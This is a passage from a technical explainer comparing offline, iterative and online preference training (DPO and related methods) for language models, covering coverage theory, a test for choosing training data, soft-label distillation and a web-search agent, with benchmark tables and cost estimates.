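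The two sets that included text close to the SFT model's own gave the best results. The original pairs were one of these sets because the team had run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses. A wider contrast between the responses didn't compensate for text that the SFT model was unlikely to write. This agrees with Pan and colleagues, who saw a benefit from mixing in some of the model's own responses.

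These experiments used T5 models, which were already old in 2024, and the team did not try to equalise compute. The policies were trained and evaluated on the same prompts, so the results don't show how well either method generalises. A preference model also supplied the final judgments. The study is better evidence of why a gap can arise than of how large it would be for a current model.

### How coverage improves during training

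One theoretical explanation is based on coverage, or how well the collected responses include the kinds the ideal policy would give. Earlier analyses, such as that of Song and others (2024), treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting model. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues instead track how it changes during training.

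They describe each response by a list of numerical features and write $V(\pi)$ for the covariance matrix of those features when policy $\pi$ writes the responses. The coverage coefficient is the smallest number $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

This means that, in every direction, the features vary at most $C$ times as much under the ideal policy $\pi^*$ as under the policy that generates the data, so a large $C$ means poor coverage.

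Suppose the only feature is whether an answer includes a worked example, and the ideal policy includes one in half of its answers. A yes-or-no feature that is present with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and two independent samples differ in it with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Answers with an example | Coverage coefficient | Pairs that differ in this feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 2% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 18% |
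| 50% | 1 | 50% |

A policy that includes examples in 1% of its answers needs about 25 times as many pairs as the ideal policy to produce the same number of useful comparisons. Offline training has this disadvantage throughout. In online training, the first batch must be large enough to include some useful comparisons, but once the policy includes examples more often, the next batch contains more of them.

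Kim and colleagues turn this into two results about the number of labelled pairs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining distance between the learned policy's parameters and the ideal ones, and $R$ a limit on how far the ideal policy can be from the starting model. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors,

$$n_{\text{offline}} \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \le \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

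The logarithm arises because each sufficiently large batch reduces the error by a constant factor, so cutting the error tenfold takes a fixed number of extra rounds. At an error of 0.1, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is 2.3. The total number of pairs also depends on the coverage coefficient, which multiplies these numbers. The following totals assume that $C$ is 1,000 and $R$ is 4, with all constants set to one.

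| Remaining error | Offline, at least | On-policy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 160,000 |

At an error of 0.01, the term without $C$ determines the on-policy total. As the error shrinks further, both totals grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the advantage stays at $C/R^2$, or about 63 times. If the starting model already covers the ideal responses well, $C$ is close to 1 and these bounds give no reason to prefer online training. Tang and colleagues mention experiments by Tajwar and others (2024) that fit this pattern. In those experiments, online training brought no clear gain when the highest-reward responses already lay within the range of the offline data.

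### The conditions behind the theory

The proof requires labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a judge with the preferences the developer wants. The policy must adjust the starting model's probabilities through a weighted sum of fixed features, and some setting of the weights must give the ideal policy. Each round must reach the exact minimum of the DPO loss, and coverage must improve fairly regularly as the policy approaches the ideal. Real language models meet few of these conditions. The offline result also concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't mean every offline dataset needs that many pairs.

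It also doesn't apply unchanged to data from other models, because the result then depends on the coverage of the models that wrote the responses instead of the starting model's coverage. An offline set with varied responses may therefore avoid much of the disadvantage. Kim and colleagues design a hybrid method in which half the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that developers can prepare before training. In theory, this method needs only two rounds, whatever the starting model's coverage. But calculating the fixed distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses for every prompt, and the paper's language-model experiments don't include the method.

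The theory also suggests that, with a limited number of labels, the largest batches are most useful in the first rounds of a loop, when coverage is poor, and in the last round, when the policy needs precise estimates.

### What happened with language models

In the summary experiment, Kim and colleagues used a small Pythia model and a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters. Online training ran for five rounds with new responses in each, while offline training made five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the online model improved quickly, while the offline model stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

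They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, either for three rounds online or for three passes offline. The last column below gives the model's mean score on MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and three tests of science and common sense.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 68.7 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 | 70.4 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8 | 69.4 |
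| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2 | 70.0 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4 | 70.2 |

Offline training achieved about 69% of the online improvement on AlpacaEval 2 and did as well as online training on the other tests. The online run used more labels because new responses were labelled in every round, so the experiment shows only the combined effect of fresh responses and extra labels. That effect appeared mainly in chat.

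The same paper gives some evidence on whether to replace the reference model after each round. REBEL, a related method that replaces it and fits differences in reward, reached 43.8 on AlpacaEval 2 in round 3 and fell to 42.9 by round 5. A version that subtracts the reward the policy has already learned kept improving and ended at 44.1. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the earlier calculation that repeatedly replacing the reference model removes the pull towards the original SFT model.

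### When another model's responses work better

The quality of new responses depends on the model that writes them. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's existing responses or new responses from the current model. They used the same prompts throughout and labelled both kinds of preference pair with PairRM. The table gives the scores on AlpacaEval 2.

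| Responses in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama, which already had extensive post-training, improved more with its own responses in every case. Zephyr improved more with UltraFeedback at first, then much more with its own responses. Using the two in that order gave its best result, 14 points higher than two rounds of its own responses. Phi-2 hardly improved with either kind of data, so its differences of less than two points are weak evidence.

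Sun and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the first, a weak model needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, the model is stronger and benefits from high-quality responses in the range it can already write. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's score to 13.5, compared with 20.8 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs raised the score from 20.8 to 29.3, while more UltraFeedback data raised it to 23.8.

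This helps to explain why the good responses from the final online policy failed in the DeepMind experiment. They came from one well-trained policy, whereas 17 models of very different ability wrote UltraFeedback's responses. A weak model may benefit from better text only when the dataset also includes responses near its own level. This is a plausible reading of two rather different experiments, but neither team tested it directly.

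### A test for the model's stage

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose the data before each round:

1. Take two responses from the current model and two from the offline set for each prompt.
2. Have the judge compare each of the model's responses with each of the offline ones, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. Calculate the share of comparisons that the model's own responses win.
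4. Train on the offline set if the share is below one half, and on the model's own responses otherwise.

On 300 prompts, this takes 1,200 comparisons. If the model's responses win 480 of them, the share is 0.40 and the test favours the offline set. (The formula in one of the paper's table captions counts the offline wins instead, but the reported scores fit the procedure given here.)

Llama's share was between 0.62 and 0.69, and Phi-2's was between 0.23 and 0.25. Zephyr's started at 0.40 and rose to 0.66 after a round on UltraFeedback. The test's one wrong recommendation for Zephyr came after a round on the model's own responses. The share was then 0.58, and the test recommended another such round, but this added only 5.5 points, while UltraFeedback added 8.5. When the team corrected for length, the model's responses won only 46% of the time, so the judge may have been favouring longer text.

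For Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test correctly favoured offline data, but the scores were very low. With SLiC in place of DPO, it favoured training Llama on its own responses after UltraFeedback, but that round lowered the model's score from 28.9 to 12.7. A developer should use the test to help decide what to try first, and evaluate the model after each round.

The share depends on the judge and the offline dataset as well as the model. A model can be ready to train on its own responses when the alternative is an old dataset, but still learn from a newer, better one.

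### Where the gain comes from without new labels

Iterative online methods have outperformed offline ones even when the preference model acting as judge learned only from the offline labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) cites Swamy and others (2025) and the DeepMind study as examples. The result is puzzling because a preference model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data does.

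They suggest that part of the gain comes from how the judge represents preferences. A separate preference model needs only a small final layer to produce its scores, whereas DPO has to represent the same preference through the probabilities of thousands of tokens, which gives it many more ways to fit the labels. When the team assigned labels at random, the DPO model could memorise them but the separate model could not. With ordinary labels, the separate model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of several new responses.

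Their method, DP3O, uses the separate model without sampling any new responses. It first trains the model on the offline pairs, then uses it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each pair would win. The policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log p_\theta - (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta), \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p$$

where $p_\theta$ is the win probability implied by the policy. At an $\alpha$ of 1, this is ordinary DPO. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\hat p$ is 0.7, $q$ is 0.85 and the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.7. Past that point, DP3O reduces the margin.

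Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on about 4,700 single-turn prompts from Anthropic's dataset, using Pythia 2.8B as the policy. A larger reward model provided the original labels and the final judgments. For each share of flipped labels, the table shows the average of two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
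|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but with clean labels it closed only half of the gap to iterative DPO. Fresh responses could account for some of the remaining half. However, the iterative runs also chose the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt, so their pairs differed more in quality and required many more model judgments.

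The ranking of the methods changed as the labels became noisier. At 30% noise, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO but fell behind DP3O. At 45%, iterative DPO's average win rate fell from 19.3% after one round to 12.8% after two and 11.3% after three. A bad preference model did far more damage in iterative training, where the policy could keep moving towards the model's mistakes, than when it supplied soft labels for existing pairs.

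DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller with larger models. With Mistral-7B, DP3O scored 17.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 15.1. With Llama-3-8B, the scores were 19.3 and 18.2.

### Offline pairs for research agents

Sampling is especially expensive when the model has to use tools. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to answer difficult questions by searching the web. After SFT on 33,000 complete search records, the model attempted each new task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The team paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and kept only pairs whose scores differed, which left up to four pairs per task. They then trained the model with DPO on about 21,000 pairs.

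DPO improved the SFT model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The final agent beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of similar size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. The two agents also had different training data, so the result doesn't establish which method is better.

Zhou and colleagues also ran 50 updates of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several fresh attempts at each task. The web searches alone cost about $350, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. Zhou and colleagues list the search cost of their offline method as zero, but this appears to exclude the searches needed to collect the data. At the rate they assume for other systems, 15 searches per attempt and $1 per 1,000 searches, the SFT records would cost about $500. If no task supplied more than four pairs, the 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000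 attempts, which would add at least about $315.

Offline data lets developers pay for the searches once and reuse the results in every later experiment. The pairs were on-policy at the start of training because the SFT model had written both sides. OffSeeker therefore provides evidence that one round of a model's own attempts can be useful, but little evidence about data from other models.

### What each comparison holds fixed

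The experiments differ in how well they separate fresh responses from a better judge, more labels and more compute:

| Comparison | Judge | Number of labelled pairs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, online AI feedback against offline DPO | Different | Different | Different |
| Tang and colleagues, online against offline | Golden model offline, and a smaller model trained on its labels online | More model labels online | Different |
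| Tang and colleagues, online against shuffled online data | Same | Same data | Extra tuning offline |
| Kim and colleagues, rounds against passes | Same | More online | Extra sampling and judging online |
| Sun and colleagues, own against UltraFeedback responses | Same | Same prompts | Extra sampling for own responses |
| Zhang and colleagues, iterative against offline DPO | Original labels offline, and a model trained on them online | More model labels online | 2.67 hours against 0.92 |
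| Zhou and colleagues, OffSeeker against other agents | Different | Different | Different |

Only the shuffling test changes the order of the pairs while keeping the responses and labels the same, and its results are evidence that fresh responses help. But it used small models and IPO, and the benefit almost disappeared on Chatbot Arena. The comparisons with more modern models show that a complete online procedure can work better, especially for chat, but they don't show how much of the improvement a developer could get by spending the same money on a larger offline set.

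A developer can test this with 30,000 prompts and one judge. In the offline run, the SFT model answers all the prompts before training. In the iterative run, it answers the first 10,000, and the most recently updated model answers each of the next two batches. If both runs sample the same number of responses per prompt and make one pass over the pairs, they use the same number of labels and updates, and nearly the same compute. Any consistent difference over several seeds then comes from using the updated model's responses. To measure the effect of a better judge, the developer can relabel the offline responses with that judge and retrain.

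### Choosing offline, iterative or online training

The choice depends first on where the best responses come from. If the stage test shows that a varied offline set is clearly better than the model's own responses, an offline round on that set is a sensible start. It takes few resources, and Zephyr's results suggest that it can make later rounds much more useful. If the model's own responses are already as good or better, sampling from the model is likely to help more than further training on older text.

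An online or iterative loop also needs a judge that remains reliable on the policy's new responses. The developer can check this by comparing the judge's choices with people's on a few hundred recent pairs, before the first round and after each round. If the judge agrees with people only slightly more often than chance, more rounds are likely to make the model worse. Human judges can work in an iterative loop, as Anthropic's weekly updates showed, but they are too slow for an online loop, which needs a new batch labelled before every update. At the earlier estimates, three rounds of 10,000 comparisons would cost about $45,000 with one human vote per pair, or about $255 with a language model that judges each pair in both orders.

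| Situation | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| A file of labels, but no way to judge new responses | Offline DPO |
| A file of noisy labels and enough compute to train a preference model | Offline training with soft labels, as in DP3O |
| A weak model and a varied set of better responses | One offline round, then repeat the stage test |
| A capable model and a reliable judge | Two or three iterative rounds on the model's own responses |
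| Attempts that need expensive tools | One offline round on the model's own attempts, saved for reuse |
| Cheap sampling and a fast, reliable judge | Iterative training first, then a trial with more frequent updates |

Iterative training is a good default when a reliable judge is available, because the developer can stop after any round that doesn't help. Fully online training is harder to justify, because the DeepMind team found that slightly old responses did no harm. A developer can find out how old responses can be by varying the number of updates between refreshes, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, while keeping the starting model, prompts and judge the same.
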